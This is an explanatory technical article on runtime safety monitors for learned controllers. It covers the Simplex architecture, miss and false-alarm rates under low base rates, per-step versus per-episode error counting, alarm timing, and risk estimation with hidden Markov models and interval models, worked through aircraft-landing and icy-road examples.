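# Runtime safety monitors for learned controllers: false alarms and missed hazards in model-based, regression and conformal designs

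## What a runtime monitor does and the two ways it can be wrong

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a system during operation and raises an alarm when it predicts that the system will violate a safety requirement. The alarm usually switches control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers trust. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists uses in road vehicles, air traffic control, spacecraft, walking robots and manipulator arms.

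Much of the recent interest in monitors comes from learned controllers, which are control policies obtained by training, such as a neural network that maps camera images to steering commands. These controllers can perform very well but are hard to prove safe. A monitor limits the damage from a controller's mistakes without changing the controller. But the monitor can also be wrong, either by raising an alarm when nothing would have happened or by failing to raise one before a hazard.

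*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) illustrates the problem with an autonomous aircraft descending towards a runway that a nearby maintenance vehicle may cross. An onboard perception module reports the vehicle's position, with errors, and the aircraft has to use these reports to decide whether to land or go around (abort the landing and climb away). In the paper's model, the reports become much more reliable once the aircraft is in the zone closest to the runway. Waiting therefore gives the aircraft better information but leaves less room for a go-around.

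### Why engineers monitor a learned controller instead of verifying it in advance

Engineers traditionally verify a controller before use by proving that it never steers the system from any permitted starting state into an unsafe one. This proof is hard to complete for a neural network in a feedback loop. Each command changes the state of the system, and the new state becomes the network's next input, so a verification tool has to follow the network and the physics together over many steps. It also has to cover infinitely many starting states and disturbances, so it computes enclosures, which are sets that contain every state the system could have reached by a given step. An enclosure usually contains some unreachable states too, and if one of those is unsafe, the proof fails even though the controller may be safe.

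Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, sort existing tools into two families. Some tools encode the network and the physics as one large optimisation problem, and do not scale to large networks. Others propagate sets of states step by step and lose too much precision. The algorithm in *Closing the Loop* improves markedly on earlier tools, but the paper still calls scalability the central obstacle because leading solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems. Proofs about a network alone, without the physics, scale further. Even so, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) call neural network verification "an open problem" in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, their report on an annual contest in which seven tools competed on 25 sets of benchmarks.

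For the landing, faster solvers alone would not be enough, because a proof covers only environments that someone has modelled mathematically, and nobody has an equation for how the driver of a maintenance vehicle will behave. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, similarly argues that learned controllers should not have unconstrained authority over safety-critical behaviour, because they depend on uncertain perception and on assumptions about an open world.

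A monitor has a smaller task because it only has to judge one run, from the present moment, over a short stretch of future. Hobbs and colleagues add two practical advantages. The safety mechanism does not become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the verification whenever they update that controller. They also caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller to begin with. For example, a controller that triggered a go-around on every approach would be useless, however well the monitor worked.

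### The Simplex architecture

The standard arrangement of monitor and fallback is the Simplex architecture, which originated with the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle, "using simplicity to control complexity", with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They run the fast program, allowing it only to rearrange the items, and then quickly check whether its output is in order. If the check fails or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

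Such a check is not always possible for steering commands, since there may be no way to determine whether a complex controller's command is correct. Sha's monitor instead checks the state that the command would lead to. It accepts the command if that state lies within the stability margin of the simple controller and rejects it otherwise. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is complex and provides optimised control over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region that the secondary controller can keep stable.

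With deep learning in the system the parts remain the same. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller and a monitor that chooses between them. On final approach they would work in a loop:

1. The perception module reports a position for the vehicle, and the monitor adds this report to the earlier ones.
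2. From the whole sequence the monitor estimates the risk that aircraft and vehicle will come too close.
3. The monitor compares this estimate with a threshold.
4. If the estimate is at or below the threshold, the learned controller continues the descent and the loop starts again. If it is above, the monitor raises an alarm and the fallback controller flies the go-around.

The alarm has to come while the fallback can still succeed, so a monitor has to predict violations rather than wait to detect them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

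One real-world runtime monitor is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the F-16 fighter has carried since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller here was a human, but that makes little difference to the design because the monitor works without information about how the main controller chooses its commands.

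Versions of Simplex differ in what happens after an alarm and in how much they require of the fallback. In the traditional form, the fallback keeps control permanently, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their variant can return control to the neural network, and it also retrains the network during operation. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. Sha wanted a formally verified fallback, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that advance proof, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback.

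### Trace, risk and threshold

Sha's test works best when the monitor has the true state of the system. During the approach, the monitor has only reports of the vehicle's position, some of them wrong, and the driver may still stop or go. So the monitor must estimate the probability that the aircraft can recover, rather than give a yes-or-no answer.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) define the terms for this setting in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*. A trace, written $\tau$, is the sequence of observations the monitor has received so far, for example "right, right, middle" for the reported positions of the vehicle. The horizon $h$ is the number of time steps ahead that the monitor must predict. The risk is the probability that the system violates its safety specification within the horizon, given the trace. For the landing, the specification is a minimum distance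 between the aircraft and ground traffic at all times. Skurka and colleagues mention that engineers often multiply this probability by the size of the damage, but they use the probability alone.

A monitor is a function $M$ that assigns to every trace $\tau$ a number between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm when $M(\tau) > \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the alarm threshold, so at $\lambda = 1$ it never raises an alarm.

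Even an ideal monitor, which reports the true risk given everything in the trace, would make errors. Suppose that ten approaches produce the same trace, and that in three of them the vehicle goes on to cross in front of the aircraft. Because the monitor's input is the same each time, its output must be too. It will either raise seven unnecessary alarms or miss three hazards.

Real monitors also get the risk wrong. A monitor that reports 0.5 in this example, where the true risk is 0.3, is conservative. Conservatism, the tendency to overstate risk, causes false alarms. Designers often accept some of it deliberately because, with the threshold held fixed, a higher estimate can only add alarms, so overstating the risk adds no misses.

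### Two error rates and the base rate

A case counts as hazardous if it would end in a violation without intervention, and as safe otherwise. This is hard to check once someone or something has intervened. After a go-around, for example, nobody can observe how the landing would have ended, which is one reason researchers count errors in simulations and on recorded data.

A miss is a hazardous case in which the monitor raises no alarm, and the miss rate, often called the false negative rate, is the share of hazardous cases that the monitor misses. A false alarm is an alarm in a safe case, and the false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of safe cases in which the monitor raises an alarm. In statistical testing, if the null hypothesis is that no collision is imminent, a false alarm is a Type I error and a miss is a Type II error.

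Neither rate means much without the other. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note that a warning system that always warns satisfies any limit on the miss rate but is useless. A system that never warns has a false-alarm rate of zero but misses every hazard. Raising a given monitor's threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses, so the choice of threshold depends on the consequences of each error.

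Both rates also leave out how common hazards are. The base rate is the share of all cases that are hazardous, and when it is low it dominates what an alarm means. Take 10,000 landing approaches of which 1% are hazardous, and a monitor with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| | Hazardous approaches | Safe approaches | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
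| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The monitor catches 95 of the 100 hazards. It also orders 495 go-arounds for nothing, so only 95 of its 590 alarms are correct, about 16%. The false alarms outnumber the correct ones by five to one because safe approaches outnumber hazardous ones by 99 to one, and 5% of a very large group is still a large group. For a base rate $b$, a miss rate $m$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are correct is

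$$\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}.$$

If hazards were ten times rarer, at 0.1% of approaches, fewer than 2% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. To make half its alarms correct at the original base rate, with the miss rate unchanged, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot in a study of Auto GCAS said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

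In this example, the absence of an alarm is far more informative than an alarm. Of the 9,410 approaches without an alarm, five are hazardous, or about one in 1,900, compared with one in 100 of all approaches. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how useful a monitor is. This monitor is right in 95% of approaches, but one that never raised an alarm would be right in 99% and miss every hazard.

### Three ways to build a monitor

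A model-based monitor uses a probabilistic model of the system and its sensors to compute from the trace which situations the aircraft may be in and how dangerous they are. A regression monitor is a risk predictor that engineers fit directly to example traces and their outcomes, without such a model. A conformal monitor takes a score meant to indicate danger and uses held-out examples to set an alarm threshold that keeps a stated error rate within a bound, provided that new cases resemble those examples in a precise statistical sense.

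Engineers can combine these designs because the conformal step sets the threshold, and the score can come from any source. In Luo and colleagues' driving example, a simulator predicts where the surrounding cars will be, the score is the predicted distance to the nearest one, and conformal prediction determines how short that distance must be to trigger a warning. Skurka and colleagues compare their own model-based design with a conformal monitor that uses a neural network to estimate the risk. A conformal monitor may therefore perform poorly because its score is poor. When Luo and colleagues deliberately used worse scores, false-alarm performance got worse but the miss rate did not.

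## Setting the hazard, the horizon and the reference for judging a monitor

The table of 10,000 landing approaches can be filled in only after someone has sorted the approaches into hazardous and safe ones. That sorting depends on what counts as a violation, how far ahead the monitor must look, what it can observe, and whether a "case" is one time step or a whole approach. Two evaluators who choose differently can report very different error rates for the same monitor on the same recordings.

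### The hazard, the horizon and the observations

The simplest way to define the hazard is to name an unsafe set, the states that the system must never enter. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, simulate an aircraft with uncertain parameters and call a flight unsafe once its lateral acceleration reaches 0.5 g. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, use a cart that balances a pole and call the system unsafe once the pole leans more than 6 degrees, although it can swing as far as 48. A stricter limit raises the base rate of hazards even though the controller stays the same.

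An unsafe set cannot express requirements about order or timing, such as "if the vehicle enters the runway, the aircraft starts a go-around within three seconds". Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". The minimum separation for the landing is written $\varphi = \Box(\text{distance} \geq d_{\min})$, where $\Box$ means "always". Skurka and colleagues cover both kinds of requirement by treating a specification $\varphi$ as a set of permitted paths. A path $\pi$ is the sequence of true system states, while a trace contains only the sensor readings.

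Many robotics studies monitor task failure instead. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) counts a run as a failure if the robot does not complete its task within a time limit. A robot arm can fail to stack its blocks without endangering anyone, so these error rates do not carry over to collisions, but the problems of counting and timing are the same.

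The horizon can also be defined in more than one way. Skurka and colleagues ask whether a violation occurs at any point within the next $h$ steps. In their formal definition, Mao and colleagues ask whether the system is safe exactly $k$ steps from now. If a car leaves the track after 40 steps and is back on it after 60, this is a violation under the first definition with $h = 60$ but not under the second with $k = 60$. Under the first definition, a longer horizon cannot lower the risk, because the longer window includes every violation in the shorter one.

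Hazards are usually harder to predict further ahead. On a simulated racing car, one of Mao and colleagues' image-based networks missed 27% of unsafe cases 60 steps ahead, 39% at 120 steps and 54% at 180. They list these misses as false positives because they treat "safe" as the positive result. The proportion of unsafe cases also changed with the horizon, so scores that depend on this base rate are hard to compare across horizons.

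A monitor's observations limit what it can achieve. A single camera image shows where a vehicle is but not how fast it is moving, so Mao and colleagues give their predictors a window of recent images. Feldman and colleagues use the last three readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart. If two monitors receive different observations, comparing their error rates tests the sensors as well as the designs.

### Counting errors per step or per episode

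An episode is one complete run, such as a single approach. Suppose that a monitor raises a false alarm at 0.1% of the steps in safe approaches, and that each approach lasts 1,000 steps. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in an approach is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

A false-alarm rate that looks negligible per step therefore causes an unnecessary go-around in about 63% of safe approaches. To reduce this to 5%, the designers would need a per-step rate of about 0.005%, or one false alarm in roughly 19,500 steps.

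Successive observations resemble each other, so in practice errors are rarely independent and false alarms come in clusters. A per-step false-alarm rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps means an average of one false-alarm step per approach. The average is the same whether every approach contains one false alarm or one approach in 1,000 triggers alarms at every step and the others trigger none. In the second case, only 0.1% of approaches are affected. An evaluator who wants to know how many go-arounds the monitor will cause therefore has to count the episodes that contain false alarms.

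*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the usual scoring rule. A warning at any step of a failed run counts as a detection, and a successful run counts as correct only if no warning occurs. Longer runs therefore give more chances for both detections and false alarms. A monitor that raised alarms at random at 0.1% of steps would "detect" 63% of hazardous 1,000-step runs, so an evaluator has to count false alarms per run too.

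*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that, under the any-step rule, a limit on the probability of missing the dangerous state itself also holds for the whole run, since alarms at other steps can only add detections. A per-step limit on false alarms does not hold for the whole run, because every further step adds another chance of one.

Römer and colleagues compared three ways of setting thresholds from successful runs, over five robot tasks. Two episode-level methods limit the probability of any false alarm during a run, while the third sets each step's threshold separately. With target rates between 1% and 10%, the episode-level methods raised false alarms in 16% and 13% of successful runs, and the step-by-step method did so in 35%. The step-by-step method missed 9% of failures, compared with 28% and 41% for the episode-level methods,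 as one would expect from a more sensitive setting of the same monitor. The episode-level methods still exceeded their target rates, but their guarantee covers only runs that resemble the calibration runs, and the researchers had deliberately altered some test scenes.

Some designs count false alarms over even longer periods. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs, where a false alarm means rejecting a correct model. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) restarts its monitor with each episode, so its limit applies per episode. At an airport with 100 safe landings a day, a 5% limit per landing still permits an average of five false alarms a day.

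Episode length can also make a monitor look better than it is. In the simulated experiments in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), all 262 failures were runs that reached the 220-step time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. One of the paper's monitors counts how long the robot arm has gone without moving appreciably. Over whole episodes, it gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one in 98% of pairs. With only the early part of each episode, the figure fell to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

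### Alarms that come too late

An alarm that comes when the aircraft can no longer climb away is too late to prevent the impact, so an evaluator should count it as a miss. Otherwise, a monitor that raised an alarm only at the moment of impact would have no misses and no false alarms.

The usual remedy is to count an alarm as a detection only if it comes at least a minimum lead time $\ell$ before the violation. Feldman and colleagues set $\ell$ to 0.25 seconds to give the pilot time to react, and count any later alert as a miss. The lead time also constrains the horizon. If a go-around needs ten steps, a monitor with a horizon of eight predicts only collisions that the go-around can no longer prevent. The 25-step horizon that Skurka and colleagues use for their smaller airport model would leave about 15 steps in which an alarm is still useful. Evaluators also need a rule for early alarms.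 An alarm 200 steps before a collision is a detection under the any-step rule, but a false alarm if they judge each step by its own 25-step horizon.

Römer and colleagues give partial credit instead. A detection halfway through an episode earns half a point and earlier detections earn more, but the score does not account for whether the robot can still recover.

A fixed lead time is an approximation, since the last useful moment depends on the situation and on the fallback. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure that moment directly by saving the complete state of the simulator and the controller at regular intervals and restoring each saved state several times. From each restored state, they either let the controller continue or run a scripted recovery in which the arm stops, releases any object it holds and backs away. The "recoverability horizon" is the last saved state from which the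 chosen response still succeeds with an estimated probability of at least 50%.

One study examined 66 failures of a learned controller that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Only 14 of these runs contained a state from which continuing would probably have succeeded. With a scripted recovery, the number rose to 33. In the 13 runs where both responses had a last useful moment, recovery moved it later by a median of 40 steps. For a deliberately weakened controller, however, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on the fallback it triggers.

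In 32 of the 66 failures, probably neither response would have worked from any saved state, so better timing could not have prevented them. Counting these failures as misses would attribute the fallback's limits to the monitor.

When the response was simply to continue, every monitor they tested raised its alarm too late in more than half of the runs where they could make the comparison. But for this controller, an alarm at a random time would also have come too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, because the last useful moment often came early. A late alarm alone is therefore weak evidence against a monitor, and a comparison with random alarms on the same runs is more informative.

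### Judging by the outcome or by the true risk

An evaluator can compare a monitor's output with the episode's outcome, labelled 1 if the system violated the specification and 0 otherwise, or with the true risk, which is the probability of a violation given the trace. Mao and colleagues treat future safety as a random variable because the observations do not reveal the full state, and they distinguish predictors of the label from predictors of the "safety chance".

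The same alarm can be right under one of the two references and wrong under the other. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, describe a car that may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. Its sensor reports "dry" on a dry road and "icy" in the other two cases. In their model, the probability that the car is off the road is 1/10 after "dry, icy" and 13/22, or 59%, after "dry, icy, icy". They call a monitor correct if it raises an alarm on every trace whose risk is above a threshold and on no trace whose risk is below it. With a threshold of 25%, a monitor that raises an alarm after two consecutive icy readings is correct for traces of up to three readings.

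This correct monitor makes mistakes on both traces when judged by outcomes. It raises no alarm after "dry, icy", although one car in ten has already left the road. It raises an alarm after "dry, icy, icy", although nine cars in 22 are still on the road.

Any recording in which nobody intervened provides outcome labels, and these measure what the operator cares about. But a single outcome depends partly on luck, so it is weak evidence of whether the monitor judged the risk well. True-risk labels remove the luck but require a probabilistic model of the whole system, which nobody has for a real runway. Restoring a simulator, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues do, only partly solves the problem, because it estimates the chance of success from one exact state, whereas many states could have produced the trace that the monitor received.

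### The risk function and the ideal monitor

Skurka and colleagues handle this difference in two steps. They first define risk for a path, as if the true states were visible:

$$r_\varphi^h(\pi) = \Pr(\text{the system violates } \varphi \text{ within } h \text{ steps} \mid \pi).$$

They then connect paths to traces with Bayes' rule. If $d(\pi)$ is the probability of the path and $o(\tau \mid \pi)$ is the probability that the sensors report the trace $\tau$ when the system follows that path, then

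$$\Pr(\pi \mid \tau) = \frac{d(\pi)\, o(\tau \mid \pi)}{\Pr(\tau)}, \qquad R(\tau) = \sum_\pi \Pr(\pi \mid \tau)\, r_\varphi^h(\pi).$$

The true risk given the trace, $R(\tau)$, is the average risk of all the paths that could have produced the trace, weighted by how probable each path is. Suppose the reports for the maintenance vehicle are "right, right, middle". With probability 0.25 the vehicle is moving towards the runway, and the risk is 0.8. With probability 0.75 it has stopped and the last report was wrong, and the risk is 0. Then $R(\tau) = 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.2$.

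The ideal monitor $M^*$ is the function of the trace that minimises a chosen loss, and Skurka and colleagues choose the mean squared error. A monitor can pick its output separately for each trace, so it is enough to find the best number $m$ for one trace. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m - r_\varphi^h(\pi))^2 \mid \tau\big] = (m - R(\tau))^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(r_\varphi^h(\pi) \mid \tau\big).$$

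The variance does not depend on $m$, and the first part is zero exactly when $m = R(\tau)$. The ideal monitor therefore outputs the conditional expectation of the risk, $M^*(\tau) = R(\tau)$, which is 0.2 in the example. This result depends on the choice of loss. Mean absolute error is smallest at the median, which here is 0, so a monitor that minimized it would output zero risk for a trace that ends in a violation one time in five.

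Squared error also links the two references. Let $Y$ be the outcome label for an episode. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M(\tau) - Y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(M(\tau) - R(\tau))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)(1 - R(\tau))\big].$$

The left side is the expected Brier score, which Mao and colleagues use to evaluate their probability estimates. Only the first term on the right depends on the monitor, so with enough episodes the score ranks monitors by their distance from the true risk, even when that risk is unknown. The second term comes from chance and limited observation, and even the ideal monitor cannot reduce it.

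### Why an ideal monitor makes errors and a cautious one overstates risk

Suppose that 1,000 approaches produce only three different traces:

| Reports about the vehicle | Approaches | True risk | Hazardous | Safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Staying clear | 700 | 1% | 7 | 693 |
| Mixed | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| Crossing | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 117 | 883 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the ideal monitor raises an alarm only on "crossing". It misses 47 of the 117 hazards, or 40%, and raises 30 false alarms, or 3% of safe approaches, even though all three of its risk estimates are exactly right. Better sensors might separate stopped vehicles from moving ones in the mixed group, which would remove some of the errors. Others would remain, because a driver who is moving now may still brake.

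Now take a second monitor that overstates the risk for the mixed trace, reporting 0.6 where the true risk is 0.2, and otherwise agrees with the ideal monitor. At the same threshold it misses only seven hazards (6%) but raises 190 false alarms (22% of safe approaches).

Any monitor that misses fewer hazards than the ideal one at the same threshold must overstate some risk in this way. If it raised alarms only on traces where the ideal monitor does, it would miss every hazard that the ideal monitor misses. So it must raise an alarm on at least one other trace, where its estimate is above the threshold but the true risk is not. Lowering the ideal monitor's threshold to 0.1 would produce the same alarms as the second monitor without distorting any estimate.

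Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if $M(\tau) \geq M^*(\tau)$ for every trace, so at the same threshold it misses no hazard that $M^*$ flags. The converse does not hold, so a low miss rate does not prove that a monitor is cautious. If the second monitor reported 0 for "staying clear", its errors at a threshold of 0.5 would not change, but it would understate a risk of 1%.

A monitor that always reports 1 is also cautious, so Skurka and colleagues look for the cautious monitor whose estimates are closest on average to the ideal monitor's. They build theirs from interval HMMs, which give each transition probability as a range, and compare its error rates with the ideal monitor's rather than with zero.

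## Building a monitor from a probabilistic model of the system

The ideal monitor's estimate $R(\tau)$ is an average over every path that could have produced the trace, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the trace's length. A model-based monitor computes the same estimate without listing the paths by using a hidden Markov model (HMM), in which the system moves at random between a finite set of states and the monitor receives only an observation that depends on the current state. Because the next state depends only on the current one, the monitor can discard the history and keep one probability for each state.

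The model has to cover the learned controller together with its surroundings and sensors. It must give the right probabilities for what the system does next in each state, but it need not describe the inside of a neural network.

### Forward filtering

The standard algorithm is forward filtering. It maintains a belief $b$, which is a probability distribution over the states. Let $P(s,s')$ be the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, and let $O(z \mid s')$ be the probability of observing $z$ in state $s'$. When observation $z$ arrives, the new belief is

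$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s') \sum_s b(s)\,P(s,s')}{\sum_u O(z \mid u) \sum_s b(s)\,P(s,u)}.$$

The sum in the numerator predicts where the system has moved, and the factor in front weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The car example of van der Maas and Junges, in which the reading "icy" can mean either ice or off the road, is small enough to work through by hand. The car moves between the three states with these probabilities:

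| From | To dry road | To ice | Off the road |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dry road | 0 | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| Ice | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Off the road | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the readings are "dry, icy, icy" and the alarm threshold is 0.25.

1. After "dry", the car is certainly on a dry road, so the risk that it has left the road is 0.
2. The model predicts ice with probability 0.9 and off the road with probability 0.1. The reading "icy" fits both equally well, so the belief stays the same. The risk is 1/10, and the monitor raises no alarm.
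3. The model predicts the next step. The probability of a dry road is $0.9 \times 1/2 = 0.45$, that of ice is $0.9 \times 1/4 = 0.225$, and that of being off the road is $0.9 \times 1/4 + 0.1 = 0.325$.
4. The second "icy" rules out the dry road and leaves a total of 0.55. Dividing by this total gives a risk of $0.325/0.55 = 13/22$, or 59%, and the monitor raises an alarm.

The second icy reading raises the risk because the car has had another chance to slide off and because the reading has ruled out a safe state that held 45% of the probability. A third icy reading would raise the risk to 61/70, or 87%. A dry reading would reduce it to zero, because a car that has left the road never returns in this model.

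Sensor noise changes only the weights. If the sensor also reported "icy" on a tenth of dry stretches, the last step would give the dry road a weight of 0.045 instead of zero, and the risk would be $0.325/0.595$, or 55%.

So far the risk is the probability that the car has already left the road. To look ahead, the designers first compute the probability $r(s)$ of a violation within the horizon from each state $s$. The monitor then reports $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s)$. With a one-step horizon, $r$ is 1/4 on ice and 1 off the road. After "dry, icy" the risk is therefore $0.9 \times 1/4 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.325$, which is above the threshold, so the alarm comes one reading earlier.

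The earlier tool Prevent learns an HMM but considers only the most likely explanation of the trace. Junges and colleagues object that the resulting estimates are not conservative. In the car example, the most likely state after "dry, icy" is ice, so a monitor that considered only that state would miss the one car in ten that has already left the road.

Filtering computes the exact risk under the model, which can differ from the risk in the real system. If cars on a dry road slid off with probability 0.3 instead of the model's 0.1, the risk after "dry, icy" would be 30%, but the monitor would still report 10%.

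### Choices without known probabilities

Sometimes engineers cannot give a probability at all. Nobody may have the data to say how often the driver of the maintenance vehicle stops before the runway. Junges and colleagues therefore use a Markov decision process, a model that contains open choices as well as random moves. A scheduler is a rule that settles every open choice. Under a fixed scheduler the model is an ordinary HMM again, but the monitor does not know which scheduler applies, so it reports the highest risk that any of them would give:

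$$R(\tau) = \sup_\sigma \sum_\pi \Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\pi \mid \tau)\, r(\pi_\downarrow),$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over the schedulers and $\pi_\downarrow$ is the last state of path $\pi$.

Suppose the driver can slow down on ice, which cuts the probability of sliding off from 1/4 to 1/50 and leaves the probability of reaching a dry road unchanged. After "dry, icy, icy" the risk is 21% if the driver slows down and 59% otherwise. The monitor reports the maximum, 59%, and raises an alarm either way. This is cautious as long as one of the schedulers matches the real behaviour. But schedulers may use the full history of true states, so the maximum also covers a driver who times the crossing as badly as possible, and the alarms may have little to do with how people drive.

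Open choices also make filtering take much more computation, because each way of settling them produces its own belief and the monitor has to track them all. A mixture of other beliefs can never be riskier than all of them, so the monitor may drop it. Even then, Junges and colleagues construct models with $2n+1$ states in which $2^n$ beliefs remain. Dropping more is unsafe, because a belief that looks low-risk now can become the riskiest after later observations. Rounding small probabilities to zero is also unsafe, because a later observation may be possible only from a state that the rounding removed, and the resulting error has no upper bound.

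Their alternative is to unroll the model along the trace. The algorithm makes one copy of the states for each reading and connects the last copy to two end states, "violation" and "no violation", with probabilities $r(s)$ and $1-r(s)$. It then sends every path that contradicts the trace back to the start. For the car, each attempt ends in a violation with probability 0.325, ends safely with probability 0.225 and starts again with probability 0.45. The probability $x$ of eventually reaching "violation" satisfies

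$$x = 0.325 + 0.45x,$$

so $x = 0.325/0.55 = 13/22$, the same result as filtering. With open choices, the algorithm looks for the choices that maximise $x$, which standard methods can do in polynomial time. The drawback is that the unrolled model grows with every reading.

Junges and colleagues tested filtering and unrolling on 50 simulated traces per model, with a limit of one second per reading. On an airport model with 41,820 states, filtering did not finish the first 100 readings of any trace. Unrolling with a fast approximate solver processed all 50 traces to 500 readings, in an average of 0.9 seconds per trace. The number of states was a poor predictor of difficulty. Filtering completed every trace on a refuelling model with 90,145 states, but only one of 50 on a model of two robots with 2,161 states, where many more states were compatible with each trace.

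The fast solver had numerical trouble with unlikely traces. On the model with 2,161 states, it completed 35 of the 50 traces, compared with 49 for a slower exact solver. This weakness matters for a safety monitor if hazards tend to follow unusual readings.

### The highest risk over a range of models

More often, engineers can estimate the probabilities but not exactly. An interval HMM gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability and so stands for a whole set $\mathcal{H}$ of HMMs, all those whose probabilities lie within the bounds. Skurka and colleagues define their monitor as the highest risk over this set:

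$$M(\tau) = \max_{H \in \mathcal{H}} R_H(\tau).$$

If the true model $H^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, the maximum over $\mathcal{H}$ is at least the value at $H^*$, so $M(\tau) \geq R_{H^*}(\tau) = M^*(\tau)$ for every trace, which is the definition of a cautious monitor. The proof assumes that the interval model has the right states and observations, and that every true transition probability lies within its interval.

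For the car, suppose engineers know only that the probability of sliding off a dry road is between 0.05 and 0.15. On ice, they know that the probabilities of staying on ice and of sliding off are each between 0.15 and 0.35, and that the probability of reaching a dry road is between 0.4 and 0.6. After "dry, icy, icy" the risk is highest with 0.15 for sliding off a dry road, 0.35 for sliding off ice and 0.15 for staying on ice:

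$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.35 + 0.15}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15} \approx 0.78.$$

The opposite choices give the lowest risk, 0.37, and the true value of 0.59 lies between the two. With an alarm threshold of 0.7, the interval monitor would raise an alarm and the ideal monitor would not.

Skurka and colleagues prove that a monitor can compare $M(\tau)$ with the threshold in polynomial time. Their procedure builds on unrolling:

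1. For each state, compute the highest probability of a violation within the horizon that the intervals allow.
2. Unroll the model along the trace and attach the two end states, using these probabilities.
3. Treat the transition probabilities as an open choice within the intervals, which turns the interval HMM into a Markov decision process.
4. Send paths that contradict the trace back to the start and compute the highest probability of reaching "violation".

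Unrolling treats the copies of a state as separate states, so the computation can use different probabilities for the same transition at different steps, which no single HMM in the set does. This can only raise the computed risk, so the monitor remains cautious but may overstate it a little more than the definition requires.

The extra work makes the interval monitor slower. On evadeV-6-3, a two-robot model with 2,161 states, it took 20 milliseconds per estimate, while a plain HMM took 1.8. Neither was optimised for speed.

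### Learning the intervals from data

Skurka and colleagues learn the bounds from simulated runs. The runs must record the true states as well as the observations, because the learning step counts how often each state follows each other state. The rule that turns these counts into intervals comes from a method for choosing safe actions under uncertainty, which Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) developed in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*.

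Take a transition with the current interval $[L, U]$. If the new data contain $N$ visits to its starting state and $k$ of them continue along this transition, the new bounds are

$$L' = \frac{nL + k}{n + N}, \qquad U' = \frac{nU + k}{n + N}.$$

The old interval has strength $n$, meaning it counts as much as $n$ earlier samples. The method stores a low and a high strength for each transition. It uses the high strength when the new frequencies from the transition's starting state fit the current bounds and the low strength when they conflict with those bounds, so that conflicting data move the bounds faster. It checks the lower and upper bounds separately, then adds $N$ to both strengths.

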